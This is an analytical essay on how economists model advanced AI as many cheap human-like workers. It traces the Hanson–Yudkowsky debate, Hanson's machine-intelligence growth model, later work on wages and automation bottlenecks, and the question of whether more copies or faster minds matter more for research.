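# Many cheap copies or faster, smarter minds: the human-like black box in economic models of AI

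## The assumption and the dispute over it

Economists who model the effects of advanced artificial intelligence on growth and wages often treat it as a supply of workers. These artificial workers do roughly what people do, at roughly the same speed. They get cheaper over the years, so firms use more of them. The model describes each worker only by what it does and what it costs, and leaves out how its mind works. A decision-maker modeled this way is an opaque agent.

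An economy that gains a billion workers of ordinary speed and talent might develop quite differently from one that gains a few thousand minds that think a hundred times as fast, or a handful that can solve problems no person can. Some predictions may not depend on which of these a model assumes.

The dispute over the assumption comes from a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November and December 2008, on their shared blog *Overcoming Bias*, they argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a single system might pull far ahead of everyone else by rewriting its own design. Hanson expected many competing projects to copy each other's advances, so that growth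 would speed up across the whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and comments. They also debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's encyclopaedia entry of the same name.

Hanson thought about AI mostly through emulations, or ems. An em is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to do that person's work. In a post of 22 November 2008, he described how ems might arrive. Projects would first spend whatever it took to get one sane, cooperative emulation. They would then cut its running cost by trying many shortcuts, checking each time that the em still behaved sensibly. Sales would begin once the cost fell well below the wages of some profession whose members were available for scanning. Firms could then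 make as many ems as they wanted.

An em is the clearest case of a human-like worker because it starts as a copy of a human. It is also a natural example of an opaque agent because, on Hanson's account, its makers need to reproduce the brain faithfully but can do a lot of business without understanding it.

### The exchange of December 2008

On 8 December Yudkowsky tried to name what he found hardest to accept in Hanson's analyses, which was the number of opaque agents in them. He called these "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", except that there were more of them and they cost less to build, teach and run. "They aren't even any faster, let alone smarter," he added. He also complained that Hanson modelled ems and AIs identically. He was right about at least the formal work. The announcement of Hanson (1998), *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, offered a single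 growth model for "uploads or AIs" ("upload" is another word for em).

Yudkowsky thought the world predicted by such a model was far too familiar. Labour became cheaper along with computing, the economy doubled in about a month instead of sixteen years, and everything else stayed the same. He started instead from the physical brain. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so he saw no physical obstacle to running a brain a million times faster. He also saw no reason to suppose that evolution had brought the brain's design close to the best possible. He wrote that the core of his argument was what happens when someone opens the black boxes and starts changing what is inside.

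Yudkowsky's complaint was not quite fair to Hanson's whole picture. Hanson replied in the comments that he had written explicitly about communities of faster ems, and he had. In his post of 22 November, firms assign their fastest ems to urgent projects, such as designing better computer chips, and groups of sped-up ems form sped-up organisations and even cities. But his equations left out speed. Yudkowsky had made the point more exactly four days earlier, after reading Hanson's growth paper, when he observed that it never mentions the effect of having faster-than-human minds around.

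Hanson replied on 9 December, in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, that every solvable model leaves out nearly everything and makes false assumptions. Physicists treat masses as points and surfaces as frictionless until they have a reason not to. Economists likewise start with people who are identical, live for ever, know everything and make no mental mistakes, and they add realism where a question demands it. The important question in each case is which omissions would mislead most. He also found it odd to hear that economic models assume too much humanity, because the usual complaint is that they assume too little. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are ...".

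This is a fair answer to one reading of Yudkowsky's objection. The agent in a textbook model has no childhood, moods or loyalties, and Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that AIs are more like economic agents than humans are. But he was objecting to the human-like quantities in the models. Anyone building a growth model has to specify how much an agent gets done in an hour and how that amount changes when firms spend more on computing. If the modeller takes both from human workers, the agents are human in the respect that matters for growth, even if they don't have a human psychology.

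Hanson then asked how economic models could capture AIs better. Like ems, AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at varied speeds. Unlike ems, they might also buy and sell parts of minds, and open their minds to inspection to prove that they were committed to a course of action or sincerely believed what they said. He added that an agent that deceives itself would sincerely hold its false beliefs, so an inspector might also need an audit trail of how those beliefs arose.

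Yudkowsky thought this list still missed the main item, which was that AIs could expand their brains with more hardware and redesign their own software. He expected much steeper gains from these changes than from mere speed, "let alone 'more populous'". Hanson replied that he had not left them out, because economists assume that every product can improve in cost and performance, and that includes the parts of a mind. In his view, he and Yudkowsky had been debating all along how easily those parts could improve and how much a better part would add to a mind's productivity.

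### Four claims in one assumption

By this stage the argument had run together several things that need not go together. Yudkowsky half-separated them himself when he wrote that population, time, brain size and mind design each have their own scaling law. The assumption he attacked comes apart into four claims:

1. Number: the agents are many and cheap.
2. Speed: each of them thinks at about the pace of a person, where speed means how much thinking one mind does, step after step, per hour of calendar time.
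3. Ability: given the same amount of thinking, each can solve the problems a person can solve, and about as well.
4. Opacity: a model can leave out how their minds work and still give the right answers.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson disputed that software is easy to copy, so neither disputed that there could be many copies. They disagreed about the normal use of more computing power, and each treated the other's answer as a side issue. Yudkowsky admitted that he rarely thought about more than one box at a time, and that when he imagined more hardware, he asked how to build a bigger brain with it. Hanson mostly imagined using the same hardware to run more brains.

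Hanson's own scenario drops the claim about speed. His ems have human minds and come in large numbers, but some of them run fast. The scenario is coherent, so the claim about speed can fail while the claim about ability holds.

Ems start with human ability because they are copies of human brains. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that engineers design from scratch, so a modeller who assumes human ability for such an AI needs a separate argument. Hanson expected that minds could be improved in a vast range of ways, but that the easy improvements would come first and the rest, judging from his experience of AI research, would be very hard.

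Opacity is a claim about the model more than about the agents, and it can hold even if the other three fail. Suppose AIs redesign themselves and double their productivity every year. An economist could still model the doubling without modeling the redesign, as Hanson proposed when he treated pieces of mind as products that improve. If the economist can estimate the doubling rate from past experience, the AIs can remain a black box. Yudkowsky believed that past experience does not supply the rate, and that one has to study how minds work to have any idea of it.

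The same disagreement had already come up over ems. Hanson expected shortcuts to cut their running cost by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could achieve that without understanding the software well enough to write an AI from scratch. If he was right, cheap ems would not stay black boxes for long, because researchers would have had to learn how they work in order to make them cheap.

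The assumption of opacity can also fail if agents show their internals to one another, as Hanson suggested. Such agents might be no faster or cleverer than people, yet able to make credible promises that people cannot. This affects who can cooperate with whom more than it affects output, and the two also disagreed sharply about such cooperation.

### One number for labour

To see why speed could drop out of Hanson's equations without his regarding it as a gap, it helps to know how economists write down production. A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of labour, capital and technology used. Capital here means machines, buildings and the like. The labour that goes into the formula is usually effective labour, that is, labour in standard units, so that one worker at double speed equals two workers. For artificial workers one can write it as

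effective labour = number × speed × ability

with speed and ability both equal to 1 for an ordinary person. In this product, ability stands only for how much more a better mind gets done in the same amount of thinking. A mind with an ability of 3 counts as three ordinary ones. The formula has no place for a problem that three ordinary minds, or three million, could not solve at all.

In a simple example, a firm has 40 machines, and its hourly output is the square root of the product of machines and effective labour. Ten ordinary workers supply 10 units of effective labour, so the firm makes 20 units of output, the square root of 400. Five workers who think and act twice as fast also supply 10 units of effective labour, so output is the same. A single worker at ten times normal speed would give the same result.

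The two workforces also earn the same total wages. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Going from 10 units to 11 raises output from 20 to about 20.98, so the marginal product is close to 1. In standard theory, a firm under competition pays roughly the marginal product for each unit of labour. An ordinary worker earns about 1 an hour, and a double-speed worker, who supplies two units, earns about 2. The firm's wage bill is 10 in either case, and the owners of the machines keep the other 10. An economist could not tell from output, total wages and profits which workforce the firm had employed.

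In a comment of 4 December, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson defended this merging of speed and numbers as standard practice. Economists have many ways of modelling the details of teams and labour markets, he explained, but the simplest models should have one aggregate quantity of labour, which implicitly combines the number of workers, their hours, how fast they think and how well trained they are. He warned that anyone who builds a model with thinking speed as its only variable is assuming, without saying so, that everything else about labour stays constant. But in practice, a research employer such as Intel will trade a worker's speed, in the sense of hours per week, against salary and experience.

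Yudkowsky answered with the old joke about nine women having a baby in one month. He argued that adding a hundred times as many people to a project has nothing like the effect of letting the same people work a hundred times as long, as managers of software projects know well. Hanson partly conceded the point, writing that a model could reasonably use a different function for how the research sector's labour depends on the speed of its workers.

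That concession shifts the dispute from the whole model to the kind of work being done. Some jobs fit the product formula. If a firm has a thousand routine letters to answer, ten ordinary clerks and five double-speed clerks will finish at the same time. For other jobs, the number of workers matters more than their speed. Ten guards can watch ten doors at once, but five fast guards have to leave half of them unattended. Speed matters more when each step has to wait for the one before. If a calculation has twenty such steps and each takes an ordinary worker a day, one double-speed worker finishes in ten days. Ten ordinary workers need twenty, because only one can work at a time.

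The question, then, is for which kinds of work it matters whether AI provides more copies or faster minds, and how much of the economy consists of such work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* begins by distinguishing AI used in the ordinary production of goods and services from AI used to create new ideas and technologies. Much of ordinary production is like the letters. Research, which Yudkowsky had in mind, is more like the calculation, because one result often has to wait for another.

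### Which abstractions to trust

The dispute over labour reflected a more general one about how to reason without direct evidence. Hanson set out his side in November with the example of a hammer. Working out the energy of its blow requires its length, head mass and recoil, but not its colour, while estimating the burden of carrying it in a toolkit requires its volume and mass. Each description is good for a purpose, and neither is the deep or true one. He proposed analysing the arrival of machine minds with the descriptions that economists use to study growth and innovation.

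He preferred them because others had already tested them. On 3 December he argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that someone who applies a new one to the distant future has no way of finding out that it is wrong. He thought it more sensible to test ideas on nearby topics, where evidence is plentiful, and apply only those that survive to distant ones. Hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking the models of growth economics against data and against each other, while Yudkowsky's concepts, such as recursive self-improvement, had been through no comparable testing.

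Hanson's later post *Vet Abstractions* calls this his main and often repeated criticism of discussions of AI risk. It suggests testing abstractions by finding examples and seeing which abstract claims fit them, or by checking whether two ideas that cover the same case agree. He also gave a psychological reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. When people think about remote and general matters, he said, they tend to become more confident in simple theories and to neglect messy details. The warning is good, but it also seems to apply to a theory that treats the whole future workforce as a single number.

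One of Yudkowsky's several replies concerned the toolkit. He pointed out that volume and mass alone do not determine how awkward an object is to carry. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but it would be awkward to carry in any bag. Hanson would add shape to his list as soon as someone mentioned the pin, but only because he could picture packing it. An abstraction works for the objects that people had in mind when they chose it. To know whether it will work for an unfamiliar one, somebody has to think about the mechanism.

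He also argued that several theories can fit the same historical record. Moore's Law, the long-run trend towards more computing power for the same money, might describe progress as a function of calendar time, as a result of rising investment with diminishing returns, or as the output of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the record because the researchers' brains ran at the same speed throughout, but they give different forecasts once the researchers themselves run on the newest chips.

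Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether computing would have kept improving at the same pace per calendar year if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. He also asked which well-tested theory gives the answer. Hanson pointed to his own growth paper as an early, crude attempt of a kind he found promising.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument concerned Hanson's paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which applies a growth model to machines that take over human jobs. No economist had ever observed such an economy. If the model still counted as tested, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to say how many new assumptions a model could add before it no longer did. On 8 December he compared the paper with a small model of his own, in which researchers run on the computers they are improving. He thought that if the two models were judged only by how far experience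 constrained their mathematics, Hanson's could at best tie, because Yudkowsky's introduced fewer new quantities.

Hanson replied that the blog's readers could not judge this but that the specialists who had spent decades on growth models could. Yudkowsky doubted that the specialists' training qualified them to judge it. He wrote that their professional experience was entirely with humans and that he would expect their standards to work for humans, "full stop". The two got as far as discussing which economist might act as referee.

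Yudkowsky's doubt seems well placed when it comes to speed. The nearest thing to a fast thinker in ordinary labour data is a person who works long hours, which is how Hanson himself treated speed in his remark about Intel. But a week has only 168 hours, so nobody can work more than 4.2 times as long as a colleague on a 40-hour week, and Yudkowsky was talking about factors of thousands or millions. Decades of careful testing on human workers can show that a single measure of labour works well within that small range, but this is very little guide to what happens outside it.

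This does not make his own model a better guide. It had passed no test either, and Hanson thought it got its dramatic result by leaving out diminishing returns. The argument about method does establish that the missing evidence would have to come from cases in which the number of minds, their speed and their ability vary separately. Nobody had such cases in 2008. Developers can now run one AI model in many copies, let it work through more or fewer steps, and swap it for a more capable one, so Hanson's rule of testing ideas nearby can now be applied to the point that divided them.

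## What cheap copies do to output and wages

In September 1998, Hanson announced *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that mathematically models an economy full of opaque agents. He changed the standard account of growth as little as he could, treating machines able to do human work simply as additional workers.

### The model

In the simplest version, output depends on technology and three inputs:

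Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, and L is labour. M is the stock of ordinary computers, which help people work without replacing them. K is all other capital, from factories and roads to education. The exponents α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

Hanson then splits labour in two, L = H + U, where H is the work of humans and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to take over a human job. Because he adds the two, one machine worker can replace one person anywhere in the economy, and the equation includes no other property of the machines.

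A unit of computing costs P whether it serves as an ordinary computer or a machine worker, so buyers choose the use that earns more. At first computers are expensive, and firms use the few they own where they are most valuable. One more computer would then add more to output than one more worker, so nobody uses hardware to imitate a worker. As P falls, firms buy more computers and each extra one adds less, while human wages rise with the growing economy. Eventually an extra computer adds no more than an extra worker. From then on, machine workers are profitable too, and investors buy both in proportions that keep their returns equal.

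The model doesn't treat invention as a separate event, and machines are used only once their price falls enough to make them worth hiring. U can therefore stay at zero for decades even if engineers already know how to build a machine worker.

### From 4.3% to 45% growth

Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, values he considered conservative. In his model, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year.

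In a formula of this kind, the growth rate of output, g, is the growth rate of technology plus the growth rate of each input multiplied by its exponent. Investors decide how fast the two kinds of capital grow. They want a constant rate of interest, and K earns one only if it grows as fast as output. Computers get cheaper by 34.7% a year, so investors keep buying them even as the return on each unit falls at that rate. The stock of computers therefore grows at g + 34.7%.

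Without machine workers, labour grows only as fast as the population:

g = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

Collecting the terms in g gives 0.48 × g = 2.07%, so g is 4.3% and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once machine workers are worth buying, labour becomes one more thing that investors can purchase at the price of a computer. In the long run it grows at the same rate as the stock of computers:

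g = 1% + 0.25 × (g + 34.7%) + 0.5 × g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7%)

Now 0.23 × g = 10.4%, so g is 45% and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Most of the acceleration comes from the right-hand side, which grows fivefold because cheaper computing now improves the supply of labour as well as the small stock of ordinary computers. The rest comes from feedback, in which extra output pays for extra workers, who produce more output. This roughly doubles the growth rate again.

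The machine workforce grows even faster than output, at about 80% a year, so it doubles roughly every ten months. Computing hardware has been growing at a similar pace. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite estimates that the computing capacity of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. They calculate that by early 2026 this capacity could support some 10 million minds if software were as efficient as the brain. But spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of US GDP, and a small item of spending is much easier to double than a large one.

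The monthly doubling that Yudkowsky attributed to this picture does not appear in the paper. Its shortest steady doubling time is a little under six months, which Hanson gets by raising all three exponents by 20% and slowing technology growth enough to leave the earlier growth rate unchanged. Raising them by 28% in the same way would cut the doubling time to a month and bring the sum of the exponents to 0.986. As that sum approaches one, the share of production that investors cannot multiply shrinks toward zero, and growth speeds up without limit. The forecast is imprecise, since this change moves the doubling time from 18 months to one month, but every version is far faster than 16 years.

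Hanson defended the 18 months as plausible by citing a separate projection based on the history of world growth. In that projection, the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, with large uncertainty. That date has passed, and the economy has not started growing that fast.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

Once machine workers exist, nobody will pay a human more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. The wage has to equal what a unit of computing earns, which falls with the price of computers. In Hanson's example, the wage halves every two years, so after ten years a human worker would earn one thirty-second of the original wage, while the economy's output would be about ninety times as large.

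The two results are consistent because the number of workers doubles every ten months while output doubles only every 18, so output per worker must fall. Hanson compares this to Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. A machine may cost less to maintain than a person, in which case wages could fall below what a human needs to survive.

Humans as a group could still do very well. Someone who owned a constant fraction of the economy's capital would see their income rise with output, about ninetyfold in the same ten years. That capital includes the machine workers, or claims on them. Someone has to pay for each new machine worker in advance and recover the money from its wages, either as its owner or as a lender whom the machine repays. A person with no savings and nothing to sell except labour would be ruined. How people fare in the model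 therefore depends heavily on what they own when the change comes, and the model takes the pattern of ownership as given.

### Changing the assumptions

Hanson tried several variations, which affect wages and output quite differently. In one, customers want some services only from a real person, perhaps for reasons of status. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, out of labour's original 0.25, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This slows growth only modestly, but instead of falling, wages now rise with output per person, by roughly 30% a year on the same numbers.

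In another version, Hanson drops the assumption that machines become able to do every job at the same price, and ranks jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers first take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Because each job makes the others more valuable, the machines' work raises the wages of people who still have jobs, and these wages keep rising for a long time. They fall only when few jobs are left for people, and only if the human advantage has an upper limit. The transition can be fast. For example, the human advantage might be three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job one quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of all types of job to doing 75% in four years, if output per person grew by an average of 22% a year in that period.

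The variation with the largest effect adds learning by doing, where technology improves with the total amount produced so far. Hanson chose rates of learning that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. He then let machines take over a small part of the work, so that the exponent on human labour fell from 0.25 to 0.241. The doubling time dropped to 13 months, compared with 14 years for the same change in the basic model. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating.

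Hanson set that version aside because he wanted cautious estimates. It shows how much of their caution comes from assuming that technology improves at the same pace whatever happens to the economy.

### Copies or speed

If machine workers can run at different speeds, U can be measured in effective labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by their speed. If a worker that runs a hundred times as fast also needs a hundred times as much hardware, it costs the same as the hundred ordinary workers it replaces, and Y is the same whichever firms buy.

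The growth rate is the same too, because the derivation uses only the total amount of machine labour and its price. For the economy to double in 18 months, machine labour has to grow by about 80% a year. The doubling time and human wages would be the same whether all of that growth came from new copies or all of it came from running a fixed population faster.

It also matters little if hardware costs are not exactly proportional to speed, because employers would buy labour in whichever form was cheapest, and P would be the price of that form.

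This is the strongest case for the assumption that Yudkowsky attacked. The faster minds he found missing from the paper would not change growth in this equation. The equivalence between faster minds and more copies requires that work can be divided among any number of workers. It also takes the progress of technology and computer prices as given, no matter who does the research.

It also assumes that machine workers can fill every job. If they can't, extra copies and extra speed might both be useless in the remaining jobs.

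### When machines can do everything

Economists who have since studied full automation mostly agree with Hanson about output. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can replace people completely, including in making more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if nobody invents anything, because the machines multiply. If the machines also improve, growth speeds up every year. Human labour's share of income falls towards zero.

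Shortages of land, minerals or energy could limit growth. Hanson's numbers already allow for some scarcity, because his exponents add up to only 0.77, as if 23% of production depended on things that nobody can make more of. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income today at below 5%. In their version of the model, full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold with a land share of 5%. This assumes that machines can partly replace land. If they could not replace it at all, growth would eventually stop, but Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, because humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

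There is much less agreement about wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, natives gain overall from trading with them, though natives who do the same jobs as the newcomers may lose.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches an answer between this and Hanson's. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace each person's skills. They stay positive, because computing power used to replace a person is not available for anything else, but they stop rising. Output keeps growing as fast as the supply of computing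 power, so labour's share of income still goes to zero.

Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers left to form a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would earn their old wages. If those wages were more than the workers added to the AI economy, their move would increase total output, and in a competitive market they would already have moved.

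This argument holds only if the people in the zone have everything they need. Restrepo notes that it fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for some other scarce resource. Hanson's model implicitly includes such a resource, because its exponents add up to less than one, and the wage falls in that model. Trammell and Korinek show that ordinary equipment can have a similar effect. When robots become more efficient, investors put their money into robots instead of tools for human workers, and human wages can fall. So whether cheap copies make human workers poorer depends more on what else production requires, and who has to share it, than on the copies themselves.

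How wages reach that end point depends on whether hardware or software limits AI. If computing power is scarce while AI is spreading, firms automate a task only when it becomes worth the hardware, and wages in each occupation change smoothly. If hardware is plentiful but the software is still missing, Restrepo finds that wages change abruptly, because workers lose a scarcity premium at once when their last remaining task is automated.

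### The jobs that remain

All these results follow from the premise that machines can do everything, or at least everything that growth depends on. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* makes the best-known case for caution about that premise. It starts from the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become so cheap. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and hard to improve, so growth may depend mostly on the industries where productivity grows slowly.

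The crucial quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, each performed in an amount of 1, so that output is also 1. AI then raises the amount of the first task to 100, while the second stays at 1. With an elasticity of one, output rises to 10 and would keep rising without limit if the first task kept expanding. With an elasticity of one half, output rises only to 1.98 and can never exceed 2. The second task is then a bottleneck, an input that limits output because more of the other inputs cannot replace it.

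Hanson's ranked jobs have an elasticity of one. They complement each other, but weakly enough that machines in some jobs can make the economy grow indefinitely while people do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* uses an elasticity below one, and the outcome is far more familiar. In one example, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two thirds of all income even though they do a shrinking share of the work.

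Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since quantified this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper they describe as preliminary. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some of them. If AI took over everything that software does now, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by less than 1%. If it took over half of all human labour, roughly the part that people could do from a computer at home, output would rise by about 18%. In this second case, output would rise by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5, and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

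These results depend heavily on the elasticity. In Hanson's variation with human-only jobs, humans kept an exponent of 0.05, and the economy still doubled every 27 months. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which 5% of tasks can never be automated. With their elasticity, unlimited productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

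Faster copies cannot overcome the limit on growth here any more than additional copies can, because infinite productivity already includes both infinitely many copies and infinitely fast ones. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do extremely fast while people still decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti support an elasticity of 0.3 with a large literature that measures how easily firms replace labour with capital and almost always finds values below one. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to about 3% now, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. This is what one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else.

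But all this evidence comes from machines that do particular things. A combine harvester cannot take up nursing when nurses are scarce, whereas a copy of a capable person could move to whatever work was short of people. An emulation with a robot body could, by definition, do whatever the original person did. We can learn from the historical record what happens while some jobs are closed to machines, but not how long those jobs will stay closed.

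Jones and Tonetti accept that if machines take over every task, the limit on growth in their model disappears and growth explodes there too. They ran two simulations of how soon this might happen. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite around 2060, which is best read as a sign that the model is no longer usable by then.

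The simulations rest partly on an estimate of how quickly firms have automated tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti got this estimate by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, the minimum gap they can establish between the progress of machines and of people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The exact dates in the simulations therefore deserve little weight.

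Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) illustrates the optimists' side. The fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti has growth at 13% a year in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. They disagree about which tasks AI will be able to do and when, without needing to dispute each other's algebra.

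Trammell and Korinek note that new kinds of work keep appearing, often more complex than the old, so a list of today's tasks makes full automation look closer than it is. But people do new work with the same finite set of abilities they used for the old, so once machines have all of those abilities, they will be able to do new jobs as soon as those jobs appear.

It also matters which tasks are left to people. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or pays ever more for it, but it can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work. Construction would be held back if only people could wire buildings, but nothing else would have to slow down if only people could play professional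 sport. Restrepo expects that AI will eventually do all bottleneck work and that some supplementary work will stay with humans. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

Trammell and Korinek also describe a model by Korinek and Suh that connects the two halves of the dispute. While automation is partial, wages rise because each newly automated task lets people concentrate on the fewer remaining ones, where they are scarce and well paid. Once automation is complete, people are no longer scarce, and wages fall to a low level and stay there. Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise a fairly safe prediction, but the low level afterwards depends on details that cannot be settled with present data. Rising wages while AI spreads would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

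### Evidence from software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed one part of the work very quickly. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the developers' public activity with records of their AI use and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

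Each generation of tools had a larger effect on commits, the individual changes that a developer saves. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

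Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to what Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. For a rough calculation, suppose that releases depend on code and human effort through the same kind of formula as in the two-task example. If 2.8 times as much code gives 1.3 times as many releases, then an infinite amount of code would give only about 1.33 times as many. On this assumption, the developers already have nearly all the benefit they can get from AI that only writes code, and running more copies of it or running it faster would add little.

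The limit would move if AI also took over the work that now holds up releases. Hanson's model assumes a machine worker that could do this, because it could replace the whole developer. The study measures tools that still leave part of the job to a person, so it is evidence about what AI can do now, but only weak evidence about an economy in which AI replaces workers entirely. Commits are also an imperfect measure of work. Developers who find it easier to make changes may make smaller ones, and then the 180% would overstate how much more they had done.

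Another finding by Demirer and colleagues may be harder to change with better AI. In four large app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use. MIT Sloan reports that neither downloads nor user reviews rose in proportion. A shortage of testers or managers would not explain this, because the apps had already been released. The new apps may not have been very good, or people may have had little more time to spend on apps. More capable AI might improve the apps, but the limit on people's time would remain even if copies could do every job in the software industry, unless the output were useful to someone other than phone users.

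## More researchers or faster researchers

In Hanson's growth model, technology improves at a steady rate regardless of who does the research. Yudkowsky expected more copies and faster minds to affect research differently. In an aside in his post of 8 December 2008, he doubted that, under the standard theory, twice as many people would halve the economy's doubling time. If they would not, he thought, it matters whether AI adds more minds or faster ones.

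His claim about economics is true of only some standard models. His conclusion depends instead on how well research can be divided among people working at the same time.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with a formula of this kind:

dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology, as in Hanson's model, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. N is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are.

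The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more. λ could be below 1 if rival teams duplicate each other's work, or if people have to wait for each other's results. It could also be above 1, because people in a larger community can specialise more and learn more from each other.

The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect the productivity of research. It is positive if existing technology, such as microscopes and computers, helps people invent more, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made and each further advance of the same size takes more work.

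With k times as many researchers, research output rises by a factor of k^λ. If the same researchers instead work k times as fast, and everything they wait for speeds up equally, from experiments to colleagues' replies, they make a year's progress in 1/k of a year. Output per calendar year is then k times as high, whatever the value of λ. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers produce about 3.2 times as much, while researchers who are ten times as fast produce ten times as much.

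The usual measure of effective labour, number × speed, gives the wrong answer here. Substituting it for N applies the exponent λ to both number and speed, so the ten-times-faster researchers also appear to produce only 3.2 times as much. Hanson concedes that research might need a separate function for speed, and that concession applies here.

### Ten thousand researchers or a hundred years

Yudkowsky gave an example in the same post. Ten thousand researchers working for one year, he wrote, cannot do the same work as a hundred researchers working for a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years. If we ignore φ, each group's output is N^λ multiplied by the number of years:

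| λ | 10,000 researchers for 1 year | 100 researchers for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | about 3,162 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |

A hundred researchers running at a hundred times normal speed would do their hundred years of work in one calendar year. The right-hand column therefore also shows what this small, fast team would produce in the one year the large team has.

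Adding φ back does not change which group produces more technology. In the research equation, the final level of technology depends on the starting level and on the sum of N^λ over the years. The value of φ determines how much technology a given sum produces, but a larger sum always produces more. At λ = 1, the two groups produce the same amount for every value of φ.

In the equation, every new idea reaches every researcher at once, so the 10,000 build on each other's results as fully in one year as the other group does in a century. The longer period therefore gives that group no advantage through φ, which represents building on earlier ideas. If discoveries have to come one after another, the equation can reflect that only through a lower λ.

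### When doubling the population halves the doubling time

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model in which Yudkowsky's claim about economics is false. Each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so a larger population produces more inventions. Everyone can use all of them, because the cost of an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it. In the simplest version, λ and φ both equal 1 and N is the whole population. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population, so doubling the population halves the time technology takes to double.

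Kremer tested this on a million years of population estimates. He assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. Population should then have grown faster the larger it was. In 1700 there were about 610 million people, and population grew by 0.33% a year over the next half-century. In 1960 there were about 3 billion, five times as many, and population was growing by 2% a year, six times as fast. Across the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth.

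Inventions spread between countries, so the model does not predict that populous countries get rich. Kremer therefore also compared regions that had no technological contact with each other and found faster progress in those that started with more people.

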